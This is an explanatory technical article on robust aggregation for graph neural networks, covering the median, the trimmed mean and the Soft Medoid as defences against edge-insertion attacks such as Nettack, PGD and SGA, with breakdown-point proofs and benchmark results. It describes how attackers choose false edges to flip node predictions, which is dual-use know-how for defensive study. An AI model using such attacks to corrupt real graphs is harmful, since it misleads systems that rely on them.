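# Robust aggregation estimators for message passing in graph neural networks

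## Message passing, edge attacks and the breakdown point

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) joined by links (edges). Researchers apply GNNs to citation networks, social networks, biological data and financial transactions. Modern GNNs work by message passing, in which each step updates the vector that represents a node using its neighbours' vectors. The function that combines the neighbours' vectors into one is called the aggregation, and in the standard models it is a weighted mean.

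Outliers can easily shift a mean. Anyone who can add false links to the graph, for instance by having a few accounts follow a chosen user, adds values to the mean and may change what the model predicts for that user. Robust aggregation methods defend against this by replacing the mean with an estimator that is less sensitive to outliers, or by giving suspicious neighbours less weight. Statisticians have studied estimators for contaminated data systematically since the 1960s, long before GNNs.

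### Node classification with a graph convolutional network

The usual test task is node classification. The model receives a graph, a feature vector for every node and the class labels of a small share of the nodes, and predicts the remaining labels. In a citation graph, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, the features record which words occur in the paper, and the class is its subject area. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained a graph convolutional network (GCN) on the features and citations of all the papers and the labels of 20 papers per class. The GCN became the standard undefended model, and most of the defences below modify it.

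One GCN layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Each row of $H^{(l)}$ is the vector of one node at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ holds the input features. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives $\tilde A = A + I$, which links every node to itself (a self-loop) so that its own vector is included in its average. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of links, including the self-loop. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero.

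For a single node $v$ the same formula reads

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in \mathcal N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\; h_u^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right),$$

where $\mathcal N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours and $d$ counts a node's neighbours plus one. Take a node with three neighbours, so that $d_v = 4$. Its own vector gets the weight 1/4. A neighbour with no other links has $d_u = 2$ and gets about 0.35, while a neighbour with 24 links gets only 0.1. The weights generally do not add up to one, so "weighted sum" would be the more accurate term, as Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, remark, but the literature says "mean" and they keep to it.

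A typical GCN has two such layers, the second ending in a softmax, which turns the final scores into class probabilities. Each layer reaches one step further out, so a prediction depends on the features of nodes up to two steps away. This improves accuracy when linked papers tend to share a subject, because the neighbours' features are then extra evidence about a paper's class.

### The citation graphs

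Most of the experiments use two small citation graphs, Cora ML and Citeseer. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023), first presented in 2022, uses the versions listed in the top two rows of the table.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Word features | Classes | Average degree | Same-class edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML (smaller version) | 2,485 | 5,069 | 1,433 | 7 | 4.08 | 80.4% |
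| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3,703 | 6 | 3.48 | 73.6% |
| Cora ML (larger version) | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 | 5.68 | not reported |

Accuracy figures for "Cora ML" from different papers can refer to different data. The graph with 2,485 nodes is the largest connected component of the graph that Kipf and Welling called Cora, and *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) also calls it Cora. That paper uses "Cora-ML" for the larger graph in the bottom row. Geisler and colleagues do too, but their edge count is twice as high because they count every edge in both directions.

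The low degrees matter more here than the size. A typical node in the smaller Cora ML has four neighbours, so it averages five inputs, counting the self-loop. Adding one false edge brings the total to six, and the false edge supplies a sixth of the inputs. Some nodes have only one neighbour, and a false edge supplies a third of their inputs.

### Structure attacks and their budgets

A structure attack adds or deletes edges to cause wrong predictions and leaves the node features unchanged. Attackers can change features too, but Geisler and colleagues see strong evidence that structure changes do more damage, and few defences address anything else. The attacker has a budget of $\Delta$ edge changes, so the altered adjacency matrix may differ from the original in at most $2\Delta$ entries, because each undirected edge occupies two.

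The budget is a proxy for the requirement that the attack go unnoticed. This is fairly natural for images, since a small enough change to the pixels is invisible. Inconspicuous changes are harder to define for graphs, and most authors settle for counting the changed edges.

An evasion attack changes the graph on which a model makes predictions, after the model has trained on the clean graph. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the model learns from the corrupted version. Poisoning is harder for the attacker, who has to anticipate how the change will affect training. One solution is to reuse edges from an evasion attack. Another is to compute gradients through the whole training procedure, as Metattack does.

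Attacks also differ in their target. A local attack targets one chosen node, and its budget is usually a share of that node's degree. At 70%, an attacker may change seven edges around a node with ten neighbours. A global attack tries to lower accuracy on the whole test set with a single altered graph, and its budget is a share of all edges. On the smaller Cora ML, 5% is about 250 edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested budgets of up to 200% of the degree in local attacks and 15% of the edges in global ones. Chen and colleagues divide local attacks into direct attacks, which change the target's own edges, and indirect attacks, which change other edges nearby.

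*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, one of two attack algorithms that recur throughout the literature. At each step, Nettack greedily makes the change that most harms the target's classification under a simplified, linear GCN. It can alter features as well as edges, and it preserves important characteristics of the data so that the changes are hard to notice.

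The other algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) adapted to graphs. Each possible edge change gets a value between 0 and 1, and the attacker repeatedly moves these values along the gradient of the attack loss and projects them back to within the budget. The attacker then treats the final values as probabilities, draws several sets of whole edge changes and keeps the most damaging set.

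An attack's result depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the defence. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the harmful edges on another model, nearly always an undefended GCN, and applies them to the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker computes them on the defended model itself, with full knowledge of its parameters and defensive components.

One argument for transfer attacks is that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model. Geisler and colleagues add a methodological reason, which is that transfer attacks test every defence on the same changed edges, and no defence can look good merely because its gradients are useless to the attacker.

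An attack can only give an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a better attack may always exist. Edges chosen to fool a plain GCN give a loose bound for a model that works differently. Researchers long overrated their defences because they lacked adaptive attacks, which are designed against the specific model being tested.

### An added edge as an extra data point

An attacker who connects a false neighbour to node $v$ adds one more vector to the sum for $v$. In statistical terms, the attacker has added a data point to a sample whose centre the model is meant to estimate. A GCN combines the vectors coordinate by coordinate, so it is enough to consider one number per neighbour.

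Suppose a node and its four neighbours contribute the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, all with equal weight, and suppose that a positive result means class A and a negative one class B. The mean is 1.0. Now an attacker adds an edge to a node whose value is −6. The six values sum to −1, the mean falls to −0.17, and the prediction changes from A to B, although five of the six inputs still point to A. (A median of the same six numbers would stay close to 1.)

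Deleting an edge has a much smaller effect. If the attacker removes any one of the five clean values, the mean stays between 0.95 and 1.05. Even after several deletions, it stays between 0.8 and 1.2 because only clean values remain.

The number of clean inputs also matters. With twenty clean values averaging 1.0, an attacker must add four values of −6 to bring the mean down to the same −0.17. Mujkanovic and colleagues found this pattern in real attacks, where the budget an attacker needs to misclassify a node is usually proportional to the node's degree.

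Real GCN weights are unequal, so the attacker's choice of which node to link to the target also matters. After the insertion, the target in the example has $d_v = 6$. A false neighbour that previously had one link now has $d_u = 3$ and a weight of 0.24, while one that previously had 22 links has a weight of 0.08. For the same value, the node with fewer links contributes almost three times as much to the aggregate.

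Geisler and colleagues plotted the inputs to the last aggregation for one node that they had attacked with Nettack. The false neighbours formed a tight cluster away from the genuine ones. When outliers made up only about 25% of the inputs, the weighted mean already lay outside the convex hull of the clean points (the smallest convex region that contains them all), so no weighted average of the genuine neighbours could have produced it. This is a single node chosen as an illustration, but its inputs have the same geometry as the six numbers above.

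How common are nodes that one edge can flip? Chen and colleagues answered this by brute force for the smaller Cora graph and for Citeseer. They trained a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and froze it. Then, for every node, they tried every possible change to a single edge at that node and checked whether the predicted class changed. On Cora this means roughly 2,480 candidate insertions per node, few enough to test them all, so the result is the exact worst case for a direct attack with a budget of one. (With two insertions there would be about three million combinations per node, which is why practical attacks rely on approximations such as Nettack.)

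| Share of nodes whose prediction one edge can change | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting an edge | 79.57% | 84.66% |
| Deleting an edge | 14.26% | 13.77% |
| Either | 79.57% | 84.66% |

The bottom row equals the top one, so every node that a deletion could flip could also be flipped by an insertion. Even well-embedded nodes were vulnerable. On Cora, one flipped node had degree 12, and all nodes within two steps of it belonged to its own class. The count covers all nodes and records any change of predicted class, so it presumably includes nodes that the model had already misclassified. It therefore measures how unstable the predictions are, which is slightly different from how much accuracy an attacker can destroy.

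Recent measurements with practical attacks are much lower. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) re-ran seven attacks under one protocol, using a GCN with settings tuned on validation data. In the evasion setting with a budget of one, the six attacks that rely on a surrogate (a substitute model that the attacker trains) flipped 26% to 32% of the target nodes on Cora and 23% to 35% on Citeseer. The seventh, a naive attack that picks edges by degree and features without using gradients, flipped 13% on Cora and 15% on Citeseer.

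These figures are consistent with the enumeration, because a surrogate-based attacker commits to one change without trying it on the victim, while Chen and colleagues tried them all. The targets also differ. Ngo and colleagues attacked 50 correctly classified nodes per run and included the ten with the highest degree, because the usual selection may underrepresent high-degree nodes, which are harder to flip. They report that the choice of targets and the training of the victim can completely distort a comparison. Both figures are high for a change to a single edge. A change that causes misclassification exists for about 80% of nodes, and a realistic attacker found one for about 30% of a harder set of targets.

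### Breakdown point and maxbias curve

In robust statistics, the standard measure of how badly outliers can affect an estimator is its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move the output without limit. One corrupted input is always enough to move the mean this way. In the running example, changing the added value from −6 to −6,000 moves the mean from −0.17 to about −999, and the attacker can choose a still more extreme value.

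Two versions of the definition are in use, and they give different numbers for the same estimator. Geisler and colleagues let the attacker replace inputs. With $n$ inputs $X$, an estimator $t$, and $\tilde X$ for the data after $m$ replacements, the breakdown point is

$$\epsilon^*(t, X) = \min_{1\le m\le n}\left\{\frac{m}{n} \;:\; \sup_{\tilde X}\,\lVert t(X) - t(\tilde X)\rVert = \infty\right\}.$$

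Chen and colleagues let the attacker add inputs to a set $\mathcal N$ of $n$ clean ones. If $\tilde{\mathcal N}$ is the set of $m$ additions and $f$ the aggregation, the definition becomes

$$\epsilon(f, \mathcal N) = \min_{m\ge 1}\left\{\frac{m}{n+m} \;:\; \sup_{|\tilde{\mathcal N}|=m}\,\lvert f(\mathcal N\cup\tilde{\mathcal N}) - f(\mathcal N)\rvert = \infty\right\}.$$

The mean of five values has a breakdown point of 1/5 when values are replaced and 1/6 when values are added. For $n$ values, these are $1/n$ and $1/(n+1)$, the lowest possible in each case, and both go to zero as $n$ grows. The GCN's degree weights do not help, because they are always positive, so a large enough outlier can still move the weighted sum arbitrarily far.

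The highest attainable breakdown point is one half for estimators whose output shifts and rotates with the data. Without that condition, a function that always returns zero would count as perfectly robust. The bound is exactly one half when outliers are added to the clean inputs, and approaches one half as the number of inputs grows when outliers replace clean inputs. Beyond one half, the outliers are in the majority, and no estimator that meets this condition can distinguish them from the genuine inputs. With five clean inputs, breaking the best estimators takes three replacements or five additions.

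The adding version of the breakdown point matches edge insertion more closely, because replacing an input takes two edge changes, deleting a true neighbour and inserting a false one. If all inputs count equally, the usual local budgets can bring the corrupted fraction close to one half or past it. A node with four neighbours has five inputs, including its self-loop. An attacker with a budget of 100% of the degree can add four more, which makes the corrupted fraction 4/9. At 200% the fraction is 8/13, and no estimator has a guarantee.

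Chen and colleagues leave deletions out of the definition because removing inputs cannot send a mean to infinity. Their enumeration shows the same asymmetry, with insertions flipping nearly six times as many nodes as deletions did.

In a citation graph, however, an attacker cannot create infinite outliers, because it can only connect a node to existing nodes, whose features are finite. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge this, treating the unbounded case as a worst-case proxy and testing bounded attacks by experiment. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge it and point out that a node with a rather different value is damaging enough. The value −6 in the example is finite and still flips the class.

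A finer measure is the maxbias curve, which gives the largest possible shift of the output for each corrupted fraction $\epsilon$:

$$B^*(\epsilon, t, \mathcal D) = \sup_{H}\,\bigl\lVert t(\mathcal D) - t\bigl((1-\epsilon)\mathcal D + \epsilon H\bigr)\bigr\rVert.$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of the clean data, and $H$ is an arbitrary distribution chosen by the attacker, with weight $\epsilon$ in the mixture. The curve is finite when $\epsilon$ is below the breakdown point, but for the mean it is infinite for any $\epsilon > 0$.

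If every outlier lies within a distance $R$ of the clean mean, the mean shifts by at most $\epsilon R$. In the running example, $\epsilon$ is 1/6 and $R$ is 7, so the bound is 1.17, which equals the drop from 1.0 to −0.17. The class boundary is at zero, 1.0 from the clean mean, so this shift crosses it. A finite maxbias protects a prediction only if it is smaller than the distance from the clean mean to the boundary, and the breakdown point alone does not give that distance.

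Both measures also describe a single aggregation, whereas a two-layer GCN performs many. An indirect attack leaves the target's own edges unchanged. It corrupts the averages that the target's neighbours compute in the first layer, and the second layer passes the corrupted values to the target. The fraction of corrupted edges at the target is therefore zero, even though several of its inputs may have changed.

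## Element-wise median and trimmed mean

The simplest robust aggregation replaces the GCN's weighted mean with a classical estimator and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Chen and colleagues did this in 2021 with the median and the trimmed mean. Both work element-wise, sorting and combining the neighbours' values separately in each coordinate of the vectors. Later papers call the median version MedianGCN and often use it as a baseline. Ruiz and colleagues had already used medians in graph networks, but nobody had yet used the breakdown point to analyse how well medians resist edge attacks.

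### The two formulas

Take a single coordinate. Let $n$ be the number of values that reach node $v$, including its own and any that an attacker has added, and let $h_{(1)} \le \dots \le h_{(n)}$ be these values in ascending order. The median is

$$a_v = \begin{cases} h_{((n+1)/2)} & \text{if } n \text{ is odd,}\\[2pt] \tfrac12\left(h_{(n/2)} + h_{(n/2+1)}\right) & \text{if } n \text{ is even.}\end{cases}$$

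The trimmed mean discards a share $\alpha$ of the values at each end, with $0 < \alpha < 0.5$, and averages the rest:

$$a_v = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} h_{(i)}, \qquad k = \lfloor \alpha n\rfloor.$$

In the running example, the node's five clean values run from 0.8 to 1.2, and the attacker adds a value of −6. The two middle values of the six are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the trimmed mean drops one value at each end (−6 and 1.2), and the remaining four also average 0.95. The ordinary mean is −0.17, which changes the node's class.

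The next table continues the example with more false edges, each adding another −6.

| False edges | Mean | Trimmed mean, α = 0.2 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.17 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.44 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −1.63 | −1.37 | 0.85 |
| 4 | −2.11 | −2.03 | 0.80 |
| 5 | −2.50 | −2.55 | −2.60 |

With up to four false edges, the median would be the same if the attacker used −6,000 instead of −6. Each false value still has an effect because it moves the middle of the sorted list half a place towards the attacker's side. With a fifth false edge, the median fails completely and falls slightly below the mean.

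### Proof of the breakdown points

Both breakdown points follow from one fact about sorted lists. Suppose that $m < n/2$ of the $n$ values are false. Only false values can lie below the smallest clean value, so the value at rank $m+1$ is at least as large as the smallest clean one. By the same argument from the top, the value at rank $n-m$ is no larger than the largest clean one. All values from rank $m+1$ to rank $n-m$ therefore stay within the clean range, whatever false values the attacker chooses.

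The median uses only the middle one or two ranks, which fall between $m+1$ and $n-m$ as long as the false values are in the minority. If half the values are false, the attacker can set the false ones to a huge number $L$. The median is then the average of $L$ and the largest clean value, so it grows without limit as $L$ does. The breakdown point of the median is therefore 1/2, the highest possible.

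The trimmed mean averages the ranks from $k+1$ to $n-k$. With $k$ or fewer false values, all of these lie in the clean range. With $k+1$ false values at $L$, trimming removes only $k$ of them, and the last one enters the average. The breakdown point is thus

$$\frac{\lfloor \alpha n \rfloor + 1}{n},$$

where $n$ includes the false values. For $\alpha = 0.2$ and five clean inputs, the trimmed mean survives one addition and breaks at the second, when two of the seven values are false. In large neighbourhoods the breakdown point approaches $\alpha$.

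### At α = 0.45 the trimmed mean is nearly always the median

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.45 to balance accuracy and robustness. At this value, their two estimators barely differ on sparse citation graphs.

At $\alpha = 0.45$, the trimmed mean equals the median for odd numbers of inputs up to nine and even numbers up to twenty. The median of $n = 2j+1$ values keeps only the middle one, so the two are equal when the trimmed mean drops $k = j$ values from each end. Here $k = \lfloor 0.9j + 0.45\rfloor$, which equals $j$ when $0.1j \le 0.45$, that is, up to $j = 4$. The median of $n = 2j$ values averages the middle two, so $k$ must be $j-1$. In this case $k = \lfloor 0.9j\rfloor$, which equals $j-1$ up to $j = 10$.

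The two estimators therefore give identical outputs for every neighbourhood of up to ten inputs. They first differ at eleven, where the trimmed mean averages the three middle values. A typical Cora node has four neighbours, so even after an attacker adds five edges it has only ten inputs, counting its own vector. Similar scores for the two models are therefore expected, and they provide little evidence about how a trimmed mean with a smaller $\alpha$ would perform.

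### Nettack with one to five edges

The experiments used Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed, a larger citation graph with 19,717 papers in three classes. All the models had two layers and 64 hidden units and were trained on 10% of the nodes. After training, Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test nodes with Nettack, using budgets of one to five edges per node. They averaged the results over five runs.

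They compared their models with the GCN and three defences. RobustGCN represents nodes as Gaussian distributions and gives uncertain neighbours less weight. The Jaccard method deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features before the GCN runs. SimPGCN combines the graph's edges with a measure of feature similarity.

The results combine the five budgets into one score,

$$\sum_{q=1}^{5} q\, p_q,$$

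where $p_q$ is the accuracy on the target nodes with a budget of $q$ edges. The maximum is 15, and dividing by 15 gives an average accuracy in which larger budgets count for more.

| Direct attack | GCN | RobustGCN | Jaccard | SimPGCN | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.05 | 2.79 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 4.50 | 4.59 |
| Cora-ML | 2.95 | 3.03 | 4.32 | 2.97 | 5.51 | 5.68 |
| Citeseer | 1.98 | 2.02 | 3.16 | 3.11 | 3.56 | 3.67 |
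| PubMed | 1.14 | 1.48 | 2.13 | 2.35 | 3.80 | 3.71 |

On Cora, the weighted accuracy is 14% for the GCN, 19% for RobustGCN and 31% for the median. The median still misclassifies most of the targets at the larger budgets.

For many targets, these budgets are larger than any aggregation could withstand. *GUARD* (Li, Chen et al., 2022) reports that 36% of the nodes in Cora and 63% of those in PubMed have at most two neighbours. Counting its own vector, such a node has at most three clean inputs, so three false edges are enough to reach the median's breakdown point. Budgets of three, four and five edges together carry 80% of the weight in the score. A single false edge, however, is always in the minority, because every node has its own vector and at least one neighbour. With a budget of one edge, both estimators beat every baseline on all four graphs.

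Indirect attacks did much less damage to all the models. On Cora, the GCN scored 9.50, the trimmed mean 11.53 and the median 11.52. SimPGCN did best on PubMed, scoring 12.46 to the median's 11.89, and matched the median on Citeseer.

The breakdown argument applies twice to an indirect attack. Suppose the target and its neighbours each have five inputs. To move the target's median without limit, an attacker has to corrupt three of the target's inputs, and each of these takes five false edges, so the attack needs fifteen. Against a GCN, one false edge would be enough in principle, though the effect of a realistic outlier shrinks as it passes through two averages.

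The change cost almost nothing in accuracy on clean graphs:

| Clean accuracy | GCN | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.60% | 87.20% | 87.00% |
| Cora-ML | 86.00% | 85.67% | 86.10% |
| Citeseer | 71.22% | 71.73% | 72.40% |
| PubMed | 85.68% | 85.20% | 85.98% |

Most of these differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The median discards most of its inputs without a clear loss in performance because papers that cite each other usually share a subject, so the middle value is a good enough summary.

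### Which model the attack was computed on

Chen and colleagues probably used Nettack as a transfer attack, although their statement that it was run "on all models" could suggest a separate attack against each defence. Nettack chooses its edges using a simplified linear GCN, and they kept the original implementation's default settings except for the number of targets. Li and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, later tested MedianGCN with Nettack and four other attacks, and state that all five use a GCN or a simplified GCN as the surrogate.

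The comparison therefore favours the median, and the scores are only upper bounds on MedianGCN's robustness to an adaptive attack.

Some evidence suggests that this bound is loose. Li and colleagues ran three surrogate-based attacks and recorded which nodes the attackers linked to their targets. On Cora, 50 nodes accounted for almost 90% of the choices, and most of the frequently chosen nodes had at most two neighbours. The attackers preferred such nodes because the GCN's degree weights give a false neighbour more influence when it has few links.

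Unlike a GCN, the median does not weight neighbours by degree. Any value on the wrong side of the middle also shifts the ranks by the same amount, however extreme it is. An attacker who knew this would look for nodes of any degree that lie on the wrong side in as many of the important coordinates as possible. Some of the edges that work best against a GCN are probably much less effective against MedianGCN.

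For a budget of one edge, Chen and colleagues could easily have run an exact adaptive test by repeating their single-edge enumeration on the trained MedianGCN, but they do not report one.

### What the median gives up

The formulas ignore edge weights, so the median treats all neighbours equally. A GCN gives less weight to a neighbour with many links, and some graphs also have weighted edges, for example to show the strength of a connection. GraphWar, a software library from one of the paper's co-authors, has an option to include the weights, but it multiplies each neighbour's vector by its weight before taking the median, which changes the values being sorted. A weighted median would keep the values and give neighbours with larger weights more places in the sorted list.

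Taking the median of each coordinate separately can produce a vector that resembles none of the inputs. If three neighbours have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), their element-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which no weighted average of them could produce. Small shifts also add up across coordinates. In the running example, one false edge moved the median by 0.05. If the same happens in all 64 hidden coordinates, the vector moves by $0.05 \times \sqrt{64} = 0.4$, and an attacker who can choose the direction may push it across a class boundary even though the median has not broken down in any coordinate.

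A GCN that averages the neighbours' vectors gets the same result whether it multiplies by the weight matrix $W$ before or after aggregating, but with a median the results differ. Chen and colleagues write the aggregation first. In the first layer the inputs are binary word features, so in a neighbourhood of five papers the median for a word would be nonzero only if at least three of them used it. Nearly all of the 1,433 coordinates would probably be zero. The code in GraphWar avoids this problem by multiplying by $W$ first and taking the median of the resulting hidden values. The order doesn't affect the breakdown point, because a false neighbour contributes one value to each coordinate either way.

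Software also differs from the formula when the number of inputs is even. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.nn.aggr.MedianAggregation* returns the lower of the two middle values instead of their average, as does the general PyTorch median that GraphWar calls. The running example then gives 0.9 instead of 0.95. For a node with a single neighbour, the layer returns the element-wise minimum of the two values. The breakdown point is still 1/2, since an attacker can add low values, but the output is biased downwards.

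Another drawback of the median is its sparse gradient. In a GCN, every neighbour receives part of the gradient during training. With a median, the gradient for each coordinate reaches only the one or two middle inputs, and the others get zero. The middle inputs can come from different neighbours across the 64 coordinates, which may be why clean accuracy does not suffer.

Zero gradients are a greater obstacle for an attacker. A gradient-based attack measures how the loss would change if an edge's weight increased slightly, but an unweighted median has no edge weights to vary. Such an attack could fail on MedianGCN even where harmful edges exist. A fair adaptive attack would need to use a smooth approximation of the median or test edges one by one.

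Sorting also uses a lot of memory. GraphWar's layer copies the neighbours' vectors into a padded array that gives every node as many slots as the node with the most neighbours, so a single highly connected node enlarges the whole array. GreatX, the library's later version, adds a faster option that approximates the median from a fixed set of sampled nodes.

### Later tests of MedianGCN

*GUARD* proposes a different defence, which deletes any links between a target and a fixed list of nodes that attackers are likely to use. Li and colleagues compared it with MedianGCN and other models on 1,000 target nodes per graph. They used direct transfer attacks after training, with a budget equal to the target's degree. The table gives accuracy on the attacked nodes.

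| Attack | GCN, Cora | MedianGCN, Cora | GCN, PubMed | MedianGCN, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 13.8% | 34.9% | 4.0% | 52.3% |
| FGA | 11.9% | 35.1% | 2.6% | 50.2% |
| IG-FGSM | 15.2% | 42.3% | 9.6% | 59.4% |
| RBCD | 10.7% | 32.5% | 2.3% | 51.7% |
| Nettack | 8.7% | 31.4% | not run | not run |

This budget stays just within the median's guarantee, because the target's own vector keeps the clean inputs in the majority. Using part of the budget for deletions does not help the attacker, because each deletion removes one clean input but also leaves one fewer addition. Even so, MedianGCN misclassified more than half of the targets on Cora.

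The last row before breakdown in the running example shows how this can happen. With four false values below five clean ones, the median is 0.8, the smallest clean value. At this budget an attacker can push the median to the clean value nearest the false ones, so a single genuine neighbour from another class may determine the result. About 80.4% of Cora's edges join nodes of the same class, so if edges were independent, only about 42% of nodes with four neighbours would have all four in their own class ($0.804^4 \approx 0.42$). This is a rough calculation for one coordinate, but it makes the low accuracies less surprising.

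In the same study, MedianGCN ran out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card when run on the two larger graphs, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes and a graph of Reddit posts with 232,965. A related estimator that uses the dimension-wise median only as a reference point for soft weights ran on both graphs and scored about the same as MedianGCN on Cora.

In the most recent comparison, from August 2026, *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested MedianGCN on four graphs of Amazon products, in which each node has a text description and edges join products that customers often buy or view together. The SGA attack was applied to the edges at test time. Since SGA works through a surrogate, this was presumably another transfer attack. MedianGCN held up better than the GCN, which collapsed, but performed well below RTA, the method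 the paper proposes.

RTA keeps 56.7% to 84.5% accuracy under the attack, depending on the graph, 5 to 8 points less than on clean data. It gives a language model each product's text and a few neighbours' texts, with a prompt that warns of misleading neighbours. It then retrieves similar nodes from anywhere in the graph, partly by comparing the texts. MedianGCN can only combine the neighbours in the attacked graph, so RTA's lead reflects its extra information as well as its aggregation, which is a plain mean. The attack also did not target RTA's retrieval step.

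None of these studies reports an attack computed on MedianGCN itself. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked several defences adaptively in 2022, but MedianGCN was not among them.

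## Soft Medoid, a differentiable robust average

A median passes almost no gradient back through the network during training, and it ignores edge weights. The Soft Medoid, which Geisler and colleagues presented in 2020, avoids both problems. It is a weighted average that gives little weight to inputs far from the others, and its weights change smoothly as the inputs change. Its breakdown point is one half, the same as the median's.

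Geisler and colleagues first tried existing estimators. A differentiable median built on soft sorting was too slow to run at every message-passing step. Estimators designed for high-dimensional data failed to filter out many of the false edges, perhaps because a node has too few neighbours.

### From the medoid to a weighted average

The medoid of a set of points is the member with the smallest total distance to all the others:

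$$t_{\text{Medoid}}(X) = \arg\min_{y \in X} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x_j - y\rVert.$$

For single numbers, the medoid is a middle value of the sorted list. For vectors, it is always one of the inputs, chosen by comparing whole vectors rather than separate coordinates. It is awkward to train with because only the chosen input receives a gradient, and the output jumps when a different input is chosen.

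The Soft Medoid replaces the choice of one input with a softmax over the total distances:

$$t_{\text{SM}}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_i\rVert\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_q\rVert\right)}.$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the weights favour central points. As $T$ goes to zero, all the weight moves to the medoid. As $T$ grows, the weights even out and the result approaches the ordinary mean.

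In the running example, a node has five clean values from 0.8 to 1.2 and one false neighbour at −6.

| Input | Total distance to the others | Weight at T = 1 | Weight at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.8 | 19.6% | 19.0% |
| 0.9 | 7.6 | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| 1.0 | 7.6 | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| 1.1 | 7.8 | 19.6% | 19.0% |
| 1.2 | 8.2 | 13.1% | 18.6% |
| −6 | 35.0 | below a trillionth | 4.9% |
| **Soft Medoid** | | **0.98** | **0.66** |

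At $T = 1$ the false value has practically no influence. At $T = 20$ it has about 5% of the weight, which pulls the result down to 0.66.

The Soft Medoid's weights are positive and add up to one, so its output always lies in the convex hull of the inputs. The element-wise median can lie outside the hull. For the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), while the Soft Medoid is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

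The effect of $T$ depends on the scale of the data. Multiplying all the inputs by ten has the same effect on the weights as dividing $T$ by ten. Training can change how strict the estimator is because the learned matrix $W$ sets the scale of the vectors.

Researchers are still studying aggregations with an adjustable statistic. *Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation* (2026) adjusts the level of an expectile, a relative of the quantile, and cites the Soft Medoid as an earlier use of robust statistics. Its analysis concerns classification risk, not attacks.

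### Why the breakdown point is one half at any temperature

The Soft Medoid has a breakdown point of one half for every finite temperature $T$. This is surprising because at a high temperature it is nearly a mean, and one outlier can move a mean without limit. Geisler and colleagues explain the result with a simple case.

Suppose that $c$ clean inputs all lie at zero and $m$ false ones all lie at distance $p$. A clean input is at distance $p$ from each false one, so its total distance is $mp$. The total distance of a false input is $cp$. Dividing one softmax weight by the other gives

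$$\frac{s_{\text{false}}}{s_{\text{clean}}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(c-m)\,p}{T}\right).$$

If the clean inputs are in the majority, this ratio shrinks exponentially as the attacker increases $p$, while the false value grows only linearly. Their product goes to zero, so the outlier's effect vanishes as it moves farther away. A higher temperature slows the decay but cannot stop it. If there are as many adversarial inputs as clean ones, the ratio is always 1, and the output grows with $p$. When the attacker replaces inputs, the exact breakdown point is $\frac1n\lfloor\frac{n+1}{2}\rfloor$, which tends to one half as $n$ grows.

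Real clean inputs don't coincide. The full proof covers spread-out inputs with a lemma that requires only that the estimate grow more slowly than the outliers. The proof also includes an argument that the worst attack is to put all the false inputs at one point.

The triangle inequality gives a more direct argument than the one in the paper. Let $x$ be a clean input, $S$ its total distance to the other clean inputs, and $d$ its distance to some false input. The total distance of the false input then exceeds that of $x$ by at least $(c-m)d - 2S$, so its weight is at most $e^{2S/T}e^{-(c-m)d/T}$ times the weight of $x$. This bound again shrinks faster than $d$ grows, and it holds wherever the attacker puts the other false inputs.

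### How far a minority of false edges can move the result

The theorem implies that the maxbias is finite below the breakdown point but does not give its size. Geisler and colleagues call an analytic bound out of scope.

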